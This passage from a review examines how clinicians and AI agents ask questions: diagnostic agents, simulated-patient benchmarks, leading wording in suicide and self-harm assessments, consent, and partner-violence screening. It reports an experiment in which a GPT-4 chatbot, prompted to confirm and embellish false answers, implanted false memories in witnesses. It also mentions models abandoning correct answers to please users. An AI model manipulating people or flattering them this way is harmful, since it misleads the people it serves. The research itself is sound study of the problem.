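Wong, Heesen and colleagues (2026), in *MedClarify*, built an agent that chooses questions by information gain. A language model first lists possible diagnoses and gives each a confidence score. It then drafts questions that could refute the leading diagnosis or support less likely ones, plus one that explores something new. The agent estimates the gain from each question, asks the one with the highest estimate, and updates the probabilities with the answer. It treats closely related diseases as nearly the same, so a question that only separates two kinds of pneumonia has a low estimated gain.

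One test case was a 50-year-old man with acute pancreatitis who had had severe pain in his lower chest for an hour. A version of MedClarify that asked follow-ups without calculating anything spent most of its ten questions on the heart, lungs and blood vessels. It asked twice about a difference in pulse between his arms, then diagnosed a heart problem. The full version also began with the chest, but it went on to ask about nausea, vomiting and alcohol, and reached the correct diagnosis.

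Over 469 cases, with Llama 3.3 70B as the underlying model, MedClarify's diagnoses were correct 5.7 percentage points more often than the simpler version's, and it asked slightly fewer questions (8.96 against 9.81). The benefit looks smaller with a better model. On one of the three sets of cases, GPT-5.1's accuracy rose from 48.1% to 50.4%, which is three more correct diagnoses out of 129. The simulated patients also made the task easier by giving clear yes or no answers, and their hidden case files could include laboratory results and scans that someone typing at home wouldn't have. The formula also doesn't prevent compound questions. In the pancreatitis case, MedClarify chose "Have you consumed alcohol recently or experienced any fever?"

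In *Beyond Uncertainty Reduction*, Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) consider how much harm a mistake would do. In their example, which is similar to the one above, a question can make reflux look more certain without settling whether a dangerous heart condition should stay on the list. Their method, CaRDI, therefore keeps two sets of probabilities, one for the most likely diagnosis and one for alternatives that should remain under consideration. It counts leaving out a severe disease as twice as bad as leaving out a mild one. Before each question, it simulates possible answers several steps ahead and asks only if the expected reduction in risk outweighs the burden of another question.

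CaRDI named the right diagnosis in about 96% of 490 structured cases, compared with 87% for the best competing method. But the two methods differ in several ways, so a fairer test changes only how CaRDI chooses questions. When it chooses by uncertainty instead of risk, accuracy stays at about 96%, but the rate at which it leaves severe diseases off the final list rises from 30% to 39%. Choosing by risk therefore reduces dangerous omissions without improving the top guess, as expected from the arithmetic. The final lists are long, averaging 15 diagnoses, and the method learned its disease probabilities from thousands of tidy records in the same format as the test. Zhou and colleagues haven't tried it on patients who describe symptoms in their own words.

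The same calculation works outside medicine. *Active Task Disambiguation with LLMs* (2025) applies information gain to agents given an ambiguous task, where the uncertainty is about what the user wants rather than which disease a patient has.

### A chatbot and a hidden clinician

Most chatbots ask whatever question the model generates, without any such calculation. In *A Comparative Analysis of Information Gathering by Chatbots, Questionnaires, and Humans* (2025), Li, Tauseef and colleagues tested how well this works at a walk-in clinic near Toronto. They randomly assigned 45 patients with new symptoms to one of three text interviews before seeing the doctor. Thirteen got a fixed questionnaire, 16 got a GPT-4 chatbot, and 16 got a medical professional they believed was a chatbot. All three interviews were based on the same list of 15 questions, but the chatbot and the professional could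 reword, reorder, skip and add questions.

Two researchers then judged whether each answer was clear, detailed, informative and relevant. Before any follow-ups, about 80% of answers to the questionnaire were satisfactory, compared with about 85% for both the chatbot and the human, a difference that could be due to chance. Follow-ups raised the chatbot's figure to 88% and the human's to 92%, but only the difference between the human and the questionnaire was statistically significant.

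The chatbot and the human differed much more in how they followed up. The human asked 48 follow-up questions and the chatbot asked 9. The human followed up on 22 of 41 unsatisfactory first answers and the chatbot on 8 of 37, even though its instructions told it to follow up vague answers. The chatbot was weakest when an answer was unclear, and let 19 of 20 such answers pass. One patient mentioned brown patches on the face and a loss of balance after a car accident. The chatbot asked how long "these symptoms" had lasted, naming both, and the patient replied "2 years", which didn't make clear which problem had lasted that long. When another patient listed several complaints, the human suggested going through them one by one.

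More than half of the human's follow-ups (26 of 48) came after answers that were already satisfactory, whereas the chatbot followed up on a satisfactory answer only once. For example, when a patient described severe back pain when standing, the human asked whether it also hurt at rest, presumably having thought of more than one explanation for the pain. Hypothesis-driven questioning would produce follow-ups like this, but scoring each answer for completeness gives no credit for them. The human also did not pursue some vague answers, such as when a patient with a swollen jaw said there were "too many to list" about illnesses in the family.

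The study is unusual because its patients were real, but nobody knew what each patient's complete history would have contained. Li and colleagues also didn't measure whether the extra answers helped the doctors. Because GPT-4 is so old, the study's account of what a good interviewer does will stay useful longer than its findings about the model.

### How much of the case a model uncovers

With simulated patients, researchers have an answer key because they write the case. Gong, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Dialogue That Heals*, divided about 2,800 cases into separate facts, roughly 24 per case. In their test, MAQuE, a model questions a patient played by GPT-4o-Mini for ten rounds. The patient reveals at most three facts per answer, speaks vaguely, and is sometimes forgetful or upset. GPT-5 makes the diagnosis from every transcript, so a model can't make up for poor questions with good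 diagnostic reasoning.

In the main comparison, Claude Sonnet 4 had the best coverage, drawing out 38.5% of the relevant facts. GPT-4o drew out 37.4%, GPT-5-Chat 30.2% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 28.8%. The limits on rounds and facts explain only part of the low coverage. They allowed 30 facts, three in each of ten answers, and even the longest sets of cases averaged only about 36 facts per case. The simulated patient's manner also mattered. GPT-4o-Mini, which drew out 39.5% of the facts in a separate experiment, drew out 51.3% with a patient who simply answered the questions.

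Gong and colleagues conclude that the models are far from being effective physicians, but low coverage isn't quite as bad as it sounds. GPT-5 got 40% of the diagnoses right from the presenting complaint alone, 69% from GPT-4o's interviews, and 85% from the full case. GPT-4o's interviews therefore produced almost two thirds of the possible improvement with little more than a third of the facts. An interviewer who chooses questions well should leave many facts uncollected, but some of the facts GPT-4o missed did matter, because accuracy was still well below that with the full case.

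Telling GPT-4o-Mini to be more thorough didn't help. When Gong and colleagues instructed it to cover the headings a doctor would normally consider, such as symptoms, medical history and examination results, its coverage fell from 0.395 to 0.350 and its diagnostic accuracy from 51% to 49%. The drop in accuracy is small, GPT-4o-Mini was a small model even in 2025, and all the models in the study now have stronger successors.

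Mohamed, Heakl and colleagues (2026) compared physicians with models in *MedRoundsQA*. They turned 1,387 examination cases into conversations with a simulated patient, and gave 60 difficult ones to three resident physicians and five models, with up to 20 turns per case. The physicians got 48% right on average and the models 27%. Even the lowest-scoring physician got more right (27) than the best model (19). The physicians also needed fewer turns, about 7 compared with 12.

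The five models were GPT-4o, DeepSeek, Gemini 2.5 Flash and two medical models, all now outdated. A newer model, Kimi K2.5, scored highest of fifteen models on the full benchmark, at 42%, but the physicians didn't take that test. The comparison shows that physicians got much more information from this simulated patient than the models of the time did, but not whether they would outperform newer models.

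A model judge rated 90 to 99% of the fifteen models' questions relevant, but those questions uncovered only 10 to 37% of the recorded information. Coverage was again a poor guide to success, since Kimi uncovered just 14%. The models struggled to find the question that would decide the case, such as whether a patient with suspected heart failure gets breathless when lying flat. In 30% of 943 failed interviews by three of the models, the model never asked it. *Evaluating Clinical Competencies of Large Language Models with a General Practice Benchmark* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar failure by OpenAI's o1-preview, which asked a patient with abdominal pain about vomiting and fever but didn't properly explore how bad the pain was, where it spread or what set it off. Better questions wouldn't have fixed a more common fault, found in 40% of the failed interviews, which was hedging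 about the diagnosis when the model already had enough evidence.

The way a patient describes symptoms can also lead a model to ask the wrong question. In one heart failure case, a simulated patient with little education talked about having eaten too much salt, and the model investigated a possible stomach problem. When a better-educated version of the same patient mentioned rapid weight gain and swelling, the model asked about breathlessness and reached the correct diagnosis. A doctor seeing a real patient might have noticed the swollen ankles. Across the benchmark, accuracy differed by 7 to 8 percentage points between patients with the lowest and highest levels of education.

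The simulated patient was also limited to the information in the original exam question. If a doctor asked about a symptom the exam question hadn't mentioned, the patient was supposed to say no, so a good question from the doctor could get a false answer.

### Psychiatric interviews

The most recent evidence comes from psychiatry, where doctors depend even more on what patients tell them. In *DIPSY*, Shin, Kang and colleagues (2026) created 345 simulated patients covering 23 disorders. Five models interviewed them for up to 20 turns, starting from "What brings you in today?" At every turn, the model had to list the disorders it was still considering, so the researchers could see whether its questions fit its hypotheses. A question scored well if it would help distinguish between the listed disorders or check for something that one of them requires. A question the patient had already answered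 earned nothing. The results below are from the version in which GPT-5.6 Terra played the patient and did the scoring.

| Model | Question score (0 to 1) | Average turns | Correct diagnoses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.55 | 7.3 | 71% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.47 | 8.4 | 76% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.43 | 15.1 | 74% |
| Qwen3 235B | 0.32 | 11.5 | 46% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.24 | 19.4 | 41% |

The three newer models are far ahead of the two older open ones, so this ability has clearly improved. The newer three are nearly equal in accuracy but conduct very different interviews. GPT-5.4 took twice as many turns as Gemini and gathered somewhat more of the evidence its diagnosis required. Llama had reasonable hypotheses but asked questions that did little to distinguish between them, and its list of candidates shrank slowly.

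Most of the models dropped alternatives too soon. On average, Claude's list contained only 59% of the disorders that the patient's answers still allowed. This is an early step towards premature closure, but it isn't clearly a mistake in every case, because the reference list includes any disorder compatible with the evidence so far, however improbable, and Claude was the most accurate of the five models. But among interviews that ended in a correct diagnosis, those with a fuller list in the first three turns tended to be shorter afterwards.

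The question score doesn't check whether the model's own list of disorders is right, so a model can score well by asking excellent questions about the wrong disorders. Two psychiatrists rated 351 of the questions, and their ratings correlated only moderately with the score (0.46).

Each simulated patient had a single disorder and met all its diagnostic criteria. The patients also disclosed any symptom the model asked about, including suicidal thoughts, which a real patient might deny to an interviewer who seemed cold or rushed. Shin and colleagues didn't test rapport, empathy or safety assessment.

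Simulated patients like these also reveal very little in response to open questions. DIPSY's patient expresses uncertainty or says there is nothing to report unless the question targets a particular item in the hidden profile. MAQuE's patient reveals at most three facts however broad the question is, and MedClarify's reveals only one. A real person asked to describe the past month might mention six things. Tuning an agent to do well on these tests could easily produce one that asks narrow questions from the start.

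## Wording questions so that they do not suggest the answer

An interviewer can ask about the right thing and still get a wrong answer if the wording makes one reply easier to give than the others. Most leading questions suggest an answer through small features of ordinary sentences, which the interviewer usually doesn't notice. Doctors rarely ask anything as blatant as "It's probably stress, isn't it?"

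### Five ways to lead

The examples below could all come up with the woman who has headaches.

| How the question leads | Example | More neutral version |
|---|---|---|
| Negative or positive phrasing | "You're not sleeping badly?" | "How are you sleeping?" |
| "Any" or "some" | "Any problems with your eyesight?" | "How has your eyesight been?" |
| Presupposition | "When did the headaches get worse?" | "How have the headaches been since they started?" |
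| Narrow options | "Is the pain sharp or dull?" | "What does the pain feel like?" |
| Approval of the last answer | "No vomiting? Good. And your balance?" | "Thank you. How is your balance?" |

"You're not sleeping badly?" is really a statement, and the patient only has to agree with it. The word "any" has a subtler effect. Leydon, Stuart and colleagues (2018), in *Findings from a feasibility study to improve GP elicitation of patient concerns*, point out that people say "I don't have any pain" but not "I have any pain", whereas they say "I have some pain" but not "I don't have some pain". A question containing "any" therefore leans towards "no", and one containing "some" leans towards "yes". "Ever" and "at all" work like "any".

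Doctors tend to word questions to favour the answer "no", as in "No pain?", because this assumes the best about the patient. Conversation analysts, who study recorded talk in close detail, call this habit optimisation. It does little harm in a routine check, but it matters more when the patient is reluctant to disclose something.

A presupposition in a question is hard to resist, because any direct answer to "When did the headaches get worse?" accepts that they got worse. To reject it, the patient has to correct the doctor. A single verb can carry a presupposition. In an experiment by Loftus and Palmer, people who had watched a film of a car accident gave different estimates of the cars' speed depending on whether the question used the verb "hit", "bumped" or "collided".

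A question with narrow options makes patients choose one even when none fits. Someone with a throbbing pain who is asked whether it is "sharp" or "dull" will pick whichever seems closer, and the doctor will write it down. A short timeframe narrows a question in the same way, since a patient who can truthfully promise to be all right tonight may be much less sure about next week.

Approving of one answer affects the answers that follow. When the doctor says "Good" after a "no", the patient learns which answer the doctor was hoping for. A "thank you" acknowledges the reply without judging it.

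### Questions about suicidal thoughts

The most closely studied examples come from psychiatry. For *How do healthcare professionals interview patients to assess suicide risk?* (2017), McCabe, Sterno and colleagues screened video recordings of 319 outpatient visits in the UK. Psychiatrists asked about suicidal thoughts in 77 of the visits, and the researchers analysed 83 such questions from 35 psychiatrists. Nearly all the patients had schizophrenia.

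All 83 questions were yes/no. The researchers classed 62 (75%) as inviting the answer "no", such as "You don't have thoughts of harming yourself?", and 21 as inviting "yes", such as "Do you become suicidal?"

| Patient's answer | No-inviting question (62) | Yes-inviting question (21) |
|---|---|---|
| No | 41 (66%) | 9 (43%) |
| Yes | 6 (10%) | 8 (38%) |
| Neither | 15 (24%) | 4 (19%) |

When the first answer was "yes", the psychiatrist went on to assess the risk in detail, and when it was "no", the conversation moved to another subject.

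The 19 patients who answered neither yes nor no described their feelings instead, usually because they had mixed ones. Psychiatrists tended to press them for a yes or a no. One woman, in tears, said she "would like it all to stop sometimes". The psychiatrist asked several more questions, but she still wouldn't give a plain answer. Finally the psychiatrist suggested that she had never actually done anything to harm herself, although she had been trying to describe how she felt, not what she had done. She said no, the psychiatrist said "okay", and they went on to other symptoms.

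In McCabe and colleagues' study, patients' answers about suicidal thoughts varied with the wording of the question, but the counts don't show which wording got more accurate answers. The share of patients saying "yes" was almost four times as high with positive wording as with negative wording, a bigger change than the fall in "no". McCabe and colleagues conclude that negative wording biases patients and positive wording does not, apparently because positively worded questions got about as many noes as yeses. But an even split would indicate neutrality only if about half of these patients really had suicidal thoughts.

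A second study took place in an English emergency department, where mental health staff assess people who have harmed themselves or are thinking about it. McCabe, Bergen and colleagues (2023), in *Asking about self-harm during risk assessment in psychosocial assessments*, filmed 46 of these assessments and analysed 55 first questions about self-harm. Of these questions, 46 were closed. Patients disclosed thoughts or plans of self-harm in 8% of replies to questions that invited a no (2 of 26) and 65% of replies to questions that invited a yes. The paper gives the second count as 12 of 20, which is 60%, but the gap is large either way.

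Patients also seemed less convinced by their own denials when the question invited a no. They looked away, went quiet or showed other signs of withdrawing in 7 of 20 such denials, compared with 1 of 9 after a question that invited a yes. These numbers are too small to rely on, but they are consistent with the other findings.

The other kinds of leading question also appeared. Eighteen of the closed questions covered only a short period, as in "Are you gonna be okay overnight?", and six mentioned going home. A patient who has waited for hours and wants to leave can work out which answer will get them discharged. Staff also asked patients to predict whether they would harm themselves again, which presupposes that they could know. One man replied "I'd like to say no" and added that he couldn't guarantee it. When a clinician instead asked a woman whether she was scared she might hurt herself,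 she immediately said yes.

The nine open questions drew longer answers, often describing conflicting feelings. But open questions can also make assumptions. McCabe and colleagues recommend "What are your thoughts about wanting to die?", which assumes that the patient wants to die. That is fair with someone who has just said so, but it is a poor way to raise the subject with anyone else.

### What the recordings cannot settle

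Neither study randomized the wording of the questions. A psychiatrist who senses that a patient is doing well may ask "No thoughts of harming yourself?" because the answer is probably no, in which case the patient's state explains both the question and the reply. McCabe and colleagues checked for this and found that patients with more suicidal thinking on a symptom scale were not significantly more likely to be asked a question that invited a yes. This is some reassurance, but the more suicidal group had only about 16 patients, so the check could easily have missed a real tendency. A scale also can't capture everything a doctor notices about a patient they know.

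Twenty-four of the 35 psychiatrists always used negative wording, and seven always used positive wording. Those seven may also have been warmer, less hurried or otherwise better at getting people to talk, so an apparent effect of the wording could be due to the psychiatrists instead.

The emergency department questions also differed in whether they were about thoughts, plans, or what would happen after the patient went home. "Do you have any plans?" is a natural way to ask about plans, and fewer people have plans than thoughts. Part of the gap between 8% and 65% may therefore come from staff using "any" more often when asking about rarer things.

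Neither study had an independent record of what the patient was thinking at the time. Almost everyone in the emergency department was there because of self-harm or suicidal thoughts, which makes 8% look implausibly low, but a person can arrive in crisis and have no plans a few hours later.

### "Something else" or "anything else"

A trial can deal with most of these problems, and family medicine has a good one. Heritage, Robinson and colleagues (2007), in *Reducing patients' unmet concerns in primary care*, recruited 20 family doctors in Los Angeles County and a town in Pennsylvania, and 224 patients with acute conditions. Before the visit, patients wrote down everything they wanted to discuss. Each doctor saw four patients as usual and then watched a short training video. The researchers randomly assigned the doctors to ask one of two questions in their remaining visits, once the patient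 had presented the main problem:

- "Is there anything else you want to address in the visit today?"
- "Is there something else you want to address in the visit today?"

Among patients who had listed more than one concern, 53% said yes to "anything else" and 90% said yes to "something else", according to *Changing one word in a question from the doctor*, a summary from the US government agency that helped fund the trial. Some patients may have said no because they had already mentioned everything on their list, but random assignment should have spread them across both groups.

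Compared with ordinary visits, asking about "something else" reduced the number of listed concerns that patients never got to discuss by 78%. The researchers couldn't distinguish the effect of asking about "anything else" from that of not asking. Neither question made visits longer. Yet medical textbooks recommend "anything else", and so does the filmed consultation that Ireland's health service uses for teaching.

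The British trial by Leydon and colleagues produced a different result. They recruited 320 patients and assigned 21 general practitioners in southern England to ask about "any" other concerns, ask about "some" other concerns, or carry on as usual. The wording made no apparent difference to how many concerns patients raised. Visits in the "some" group lasted 1.4 minutes longer on average, at 11.6 minutes.

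This doesn't refute the American trial, because there was almost no room for a better question to improve the results. Only nine patients in the comparison left without raising something they had planned to raise, three of them in the group with no special question. In about half of the visits without the intervention, patients brought up further concerns on their own. Most of the patients were also confident readers of health information and, unlike many Americans, they paid nothing for the visit. Leydon and colleagues designed the study to find out whether a larger trial was practical, and they reported only descriptive figures.

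The question's awkward wording may be another reason. "Are there some other concerns that you'd like to discuss today?" is rather stilted, whereas "Is there something else?" sounds natural. A patient puzzled by the grammar may not pick up the hint.

Leydon and colleagues suggest that asking early may matter more than the exact word. This is sensible advice for managing time, but their figures don't show that asking early uncovers more. Doctors in the ordinary visits seldom asked at the start, yet their patients also left with very little unsaid.

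### When the better question also leads

Asking about "something else" got better results because the wording encourages patients to say "yes". The American doctors who helped their patients most would therefore have broken a rule against ever suggesting an answer.

The trial also gives the best reason not to worry about the lean towards "yes". Patients had written down their concerns before the doctor said anything, so the researchers could check whether "something else" brought out existing concerns or prompted people to invent new ones. It greatly reduced the number of listed concerns that went unmentioned without increasing the number of unlisted ones. The lean towards "yes" seems to have offset the reluctance of patients who didn't want to take up the doctor's time or thought their turn was over.

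A similar argument supports asking about suicide in a way that invites a "yes". Patients may falsely say "no" because they feel ashamed, or fear that a "yes" will lead to being hospitalized or losing their children. They have far fewer reasons to falsely say "yes". But here there is no list written beforehand to check their answers against, so the argument relies on what we know about patients' motives.

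Wording a question to invite a "yes" fails completely with a child who may have been abused, because the child may want to please the interviewer and a false "yes" can send an innocent person to prison. Police interviewers therefore treat suggestive questions as forbidden, while a family doctor can ask "Is there something else?" without much risk. Choosing the wording, like deciding whether to ask about a heart attack, means weighing the harm of each possible mistake. Suggestive wording is easiest to defend when people are likely to hold back, missing the truth would do serious harm, and a follow-up question can expose a false "yes". A false "yes" to "Is there something else?" is easy to expose because the patient then has to say what it is. But a patient who agrees out of politeness with "You do get some chest pain, don't you?" has reported a false symptom without having to describe anything.

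### Is every closed question a leading question?

The neutral versions in the first table are all open questions, but doctors need closed ones too. McCabe and colleagues conclude that nobody can ask a closed question without leading, which is too broad if taken literally. "How many tablets do you take a day?" is closed because it asks for a single fact, but it doesn't suggest a number. It does presuppose that the patient takes tablets, which is harmless if she has just mentioned them. The emergency department paper limits the claim to yes/no questions, and that narrower claim is easier to defend.

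Every yes/no question probably leans grammatically toward one answer, because the person asking has to choose between "are you" and "aren't you", and has to include or leave out words like "any". But this lean doesn't necessarily change the answer people give. McCabe and colleagues treat leaning as a matter of degree, describing "Any thoughts of harming yourself" as less strongly negative than "You don't have thoughts of harming yourself?" Some questions may therefore lean too little to matter, and the "some" and "any" questions in the British trial could be an example.

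The classification can also depend on a single word. "Do you feel life is not worth living?" counts as yes-inviting, while a version with "ever" counts as no-inviting. Researchers would need an experiment to find out whether patients hear a difference between the two. They would have to randomly assign several wordings, including one that names both answers ("Do you have thoughts like that, or not?"), and compare the replies with what patients had recorded privately beforehand. Neither study of suicide questions could run such an experiment.

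"Never lead" is a workable rule for open questions and for avoiding crude forms of leading, such as tag questions and unsupported presuppositions. For yes/no questions, a more realistic aim is to ask them after an open question, word them so that they favor one answer only slightly, and know which answer that is.

### A chatbot built to mislead

Research on leading questions from chatbots began with a study that used them deliberately. In *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories* (Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024), 200 people watched a silent security video of an armed robbery. Three groups of 50 then answered 25 yes/no questions, five of which contained a false detail. One was about a security camera where "the robbers dropped off the car", although the robbers had come on foot.

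The first group answered in an online survey. The second answered the same questions from a chatbot that followed a script. The third talked to a GPT-4 chatbot instructed to confirm false answers and elaborate on them. If a participant answered yes to the question about the camera, the chatbot called the answer correct and explained that the footage had probably captured the robbers' vehicle. A fourth group answered no questions at this stage. Everyone then took a memory test and repeated it a week later. The table shows how many of the five false details people accepted.

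| | Same day | A week later |
|---|---|---|
| No questions | 10.8% | 20.4% |
| Survey | 21.6% | 29.2% |
| Scripted chatbot | 26.8% | 28.4% |
| GPT-4 chatbot with approval | 36.4% | 36.8% |

The design separates the effect of presuppositions in the questions from the effect of feedback on the answers. The survey added only presuppositions, and they doubled the rate of false memories. Asking the same questions in a chat window raised the rate slightly, but the increase could be due to chance. When the chatbot also confirmed and embellished the answers, the rate rose by another 10 percentage points. The chatbot also discouraged correct answers. When one participant doubted that any robber had a tattoo, it replied that this didn't match the records, and the participant later reported having seen the tattoo.

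The gap between the GPT-4 group and the group that got no questions shrank from about 26 points to 16 over the week, because the second group's false memories nearly doubled. The first memory test may have caused some of that increase, since it also included the false details.

GPT-4 was following its prompt, so this experiment is evidence about approval and presupposition, not about how chatbots normally behave. *Slip Through the Chat* (Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up by the same group, has the same limit. It had 180 people read an article and tested the effect of a chatbot introducing false information into a discussion of it.

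A chatbot designed to help witnesses can improve their memory. In *Collecting initial accounts using ChatCharlie chatbot improves eyewitness memory*, Dando and Adam built one that takes a brief, systematic first account from a witness, and the witnesses remembered more in a later interview. What a chatbot asks and how it responds therefore matter more than whether it is a chatbot.

### Leading by accident

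An agent could lead people towards an answer without anyone intending it. The best evidence on this comes from *SparkMe* (Anugraha, Padmakumar and Yang, 2026), in which two agents, the paper's own SparkMe and an earlier system called MimiTalk, interviewed 70 people in seven professions about how AI was changing their jobs. A model then graded every question on whether it introduced new content, took something for granted or implied a judgement.

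The judge gave its lowest grade to only five questions, two from SparkMe and three from MimiTalk. One of SparkMe's began "It's interesting that prompt writing has become an important skill for you". The other began by saying it was great that the participant had had good experiences with AI, then asked whether AI had made their expertise more valuable or reduced the need for some of their skills. That question combines approval with a narrow choice, leaving little room to answer "neither". MimiTalk asked someone "Why do you feel that none of your tasks are suitable for automation?" If the participant had just said that, the question contains no unsupported assumption, so it is hard to judge a presupposition without the rest of the conversation.

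Both agents averaged about 2.96 or 2.97 out of 3, but the scale inflates their scores. Anugraha and colleagues merged the top three of the original rubric's five levels because their descriptions were so similar. The scores are therefore enough to rule out frequent blatant leading, but they barely measure mild leading.

Five researchers with PhDs and interviewing experience read 20 of the transcripts and rated how well the questions avoided imposing the interviewer's own assumptions. MimiTalk scored 4.20 out of 5 and SparkMe 3.75, a difference that could be due to chance. The researchers wrote that MimiTalk's questions were generally shorter and more neutral, while SparkMe's were sometimes wordy, in several parts or "highly framed". SparkMe was clearly better at following up what people had said, scoring 4.00 against 2.95. These two results may be connected, because an interviewer who builds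 each question on the last answer has to describe that answer first, and the description can add a slant. A compliment at the start of a question seems the easiest part to remove, because the question works just as well without it.

Users can also lead the agent, because they often arrive with a theory, like the patient who blamed a sore leg on a pulled muscle. An agent that accepts the theory may ask "When did you pull the muscle?" and never find out whether the user did. It could instead ask "What were you doing when the pain started?", which would get the same information and leave other causes open.

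There is little direct evidence of how often models ask questions that suggest the answer. *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors* (2025) compares models' tendency to agree with users to human suggestibility. Asking "Are you sure?" is often enough to make a model change its answer, and the paper suggests that models trained to satisfy users may accept a claim because they can't refute it. An agent with that habit would plausibly build the user's theory into its next question, but this is a guess, since the paper is about models' answers rather than their questions.

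Leading questions are hard to test for with simulated patients, because the patients have to be capable of being led. The psychiatric patients that Shin and colleagues built disclose any symptom the model asks about, so "You're not suicidal, are you?" would work on them as well as a careful question. Simulated people can respond somewhat to wording. In *Reading Between The Lines* (2026), simulated witnesses gave answers 89 words longer to open questions than to closed ones, and they hedged less when the question was closed or leading. This pattern is realistic, and it is worrying if a leading question makes an unsure person sound certain. But length and hedging don't show whether the witnesses changed the facts to suit the questioner, which is the main danger with real people.

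### A rule against presupposition

ALFA trains models to avoid biased wording in general. Kim, Yeo and colleagues (2026) used a much more specific rule in *EHRNote-ChatQA*, which tests how well models answer clinicians' questions about hospital discharge summaries, not how well they question patients. They had Gemini 2.5 Pro write the questions and told it not to assume that the thing it was asking about existed or was good, bad or important.

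The prompt singles out two patterns. In one, the question states as fact something that only the answer should reveal. In the other, it opens with a comment on how things went, such as "Given the complicated hospital course". The rewrites are simple:

| Not allowed | Allowed |
|---|---|
| "What critical finding was discovered during the evaluation?" | "What did the evaluation show?" |
| "What was the specific challenge in managing his medications?" | "Was there any challenge in managing his medication regimen?" |
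| "Despite the eventual procedure, what happened next?" | "What happened after that procedure?" |

The rule concerns a question's structure, so it doesn't ban particular words. "Significant" is fine in "Was there any significant change in his renal function?" because the question leaves open whether there was one. Gemini must also check whether a clinician who hadn't yet read that part of the notes could have asked the question without knowing the answer. The same check would work equally well for an agent interviewing a person.

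Kim and colleagues had a different reason for the rule, though. They wanted realistic questions that didn't give away the answer to the model being tested. The contents of a discharge summary don't change with the wording of a question, so they could safely recommend "Was there any challenge?" as a fix in their prompt. With a patient, that wording removes the presupposition but invites the answer "no". This is usually an improvement, because a person can answer "yes" to such a question more easily than they can correct a false assumption. But the prompt's other kind of rewrite, which names only the subject ("What did the evaluation show?"), avoids both problems and is the better one for an agent to copy.

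The prompt also lets later questions refer back to earlier answers, and an agent needs the same exception. An agent that couldn't assume what the user had just told it would be tiresome. If the woman with headaches has said they come on in the afternoon, an agent can ask "What are your afternoons at work like?" It shouldn't ask what is stressing her in the afternoons, because she hasn't said that anything is.

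## Asking permission and raising sensitive subjects

Even a neutrally worded question can be unwelcome. A patient may not see why the doctor wants to know about her sex life, or her husband may be sitting beside her. Clinicians have a routine for raising sensitive subjects, but several of its steps depend on things a chatbot can't check, such as who else is in the room.

### Three kinds of consent

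An interview can require three kinds of consent. The first is to having the conversation, which a patient gives by agreeing to talk and a user gives by opening a chat. The second is to discussing a particular subject, such as drinking or sex. The third is to how the answer is stored and used. It may go into a medical record or, with a chatbot, into a company's logs and perhaps the training data for its next model.

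Agreeing to discuss one subject doesn't mean agreeing to discuss another, or to have the answers kept. A man who asks a chatbot about his bad knee has agreed to talk about his knee, but not necessarily about how much he drinks. He may be willing to answer a question about his drinking but not want anyone to keep the answer. Patients usually take a doctor's confidentiality for granted, so consent to keeping their answers seldom comes up during a visit, but chatbot users have no such tradition to rely on.

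The EU's General Data Protection Regulation generally forbids companies from processing information about someone's health or sex life without explicit consent or another listed justification. It also limits the personal data they collect to what their stated purpose requires. An agent that asks about drinking therefore needs a purpose for the question as well as the user's agreement.

### The clinician's routine

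Before raising a sensitive subject, the clinician makes sure that the patient is alone and that they can do something useful with the answer. The clinician then explains what they want to ask and why, asks whether that is all right, and makes it easy to refuse. In a sexual health clinic, the clinician might say, "I'd like to ask what kinds of sex you have, because that tells me which swabs to take. Is that OK? You can skip anything you'd rather not answer."

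Explaining why you are asking is probably the most useful part of raising a sensitive subject. *BASHH* (Hudman, 2013), a summary of British guidance on taking a sexual history, suggests explaining any question that might offend, such as one about the sex of a partner, or leading up to it with "bridging questions" that build trust. Clinicians usually have a concrete reason to give. For example, if they don't ask about oral or anal sex, they may swab the wrong places and miss a significant number of infections.

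The *2019 UK National Guideline for consultations requiring sexual history taking* (Brook, Church and colleagues, 2019) added advice on transgender and non-binary patients, because earlier versions had largely assumed that patients were neither. It also added recommendations for online testing, where there may be no clinician to explain a question. Under *Quality statement 1* from NICE, which sets standards for health care in England, services should ask about matters such as condom use and the gender of the last partner, but only at "relevant appointments".

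A request for permission can be a leading question. "You don't mind if I ask something personal, do you?" is hard to refuse, and the patient doesn't know what the subject will be. A very solemn request can also suggest that the subject is shameful. Saying "I ask everyone who comes for a test" avoids singling the patient out, provided it is true.

### When to ask about partner violence

A question about violence at home can endanger the person who answers it. The World Health Organization's *Responding to Intimate Partner Violence and Sexual Violence Against Women* (2013) therefore sets five conditions for asking: a protocol, trained staff, a private setting, confidentiality and a system for referring women to further help. Privacy means, above all, that the partner isn't there. When a woman discloses violence, staff should listen without pressing her to talk and explain the limits of confidentiality,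 for example where the law requires them to report it. If they can't support her themselves, someone who can must be immediately available.

Even when all five conditions are met, WHO advises against asking every woman at every visit. Clinicians should ask when a woman has a condition that violence may have caused or made worse, such as depression, self-harm or a sleep disorder. A summary in the Canadian medical journal CMAJ adds alcohol and drug use and unexplained digestive symptoms. Antenatal care is a partial exception, which WHO regards as an opportunity to ask all women because pregnancy makes them more vulnerable and their repeated appointments allow follow-up.

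Screening identifies more women who are experiencing violence, but WHO found no good evidence that it helps them. In trials in Canada and New Zealand, the odds of further violence were 0.82 and 0.86 times as high with screening as without it, and neither difference was statistically significant. The Canadian trial also found no important differences in quality of life, depression or post-traumatic stress after 18 months. These results don't rule out a small benefit, but WHO's experts also had practical objections. Women may find repeated questions difficult when no one acts on their answers, and staff who have to ask everyone soon ask less often or treat the question as a formality.

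The evidence for asking selectively is no stronger. WHO grades the recommendation as strong but describes its evidence as indirect, and it found no study comparing outcomes for women identified by selective asking with outcomes for those identified by asking everyone. A minority of its experts favoured asking everyone, arguing that most women don't object and that clinicians who choose whom to ask may rely on stereotypes or avoid the subject when it makes them uncomfortable. An agent would remove the objection about overworked staff, since it can ask every user with the same care, but it wouldn't relieve the shortage of help for women who say yes.

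WHO (2025) kept the advice on selective asking in its maternal health recommendations. The 2013 guidelines are due for revision, and WHO invited survivors to contribute to the update in its *Call for input from victim-survivors of violence against women* (2026).

### Does asking about suicide cause harm?

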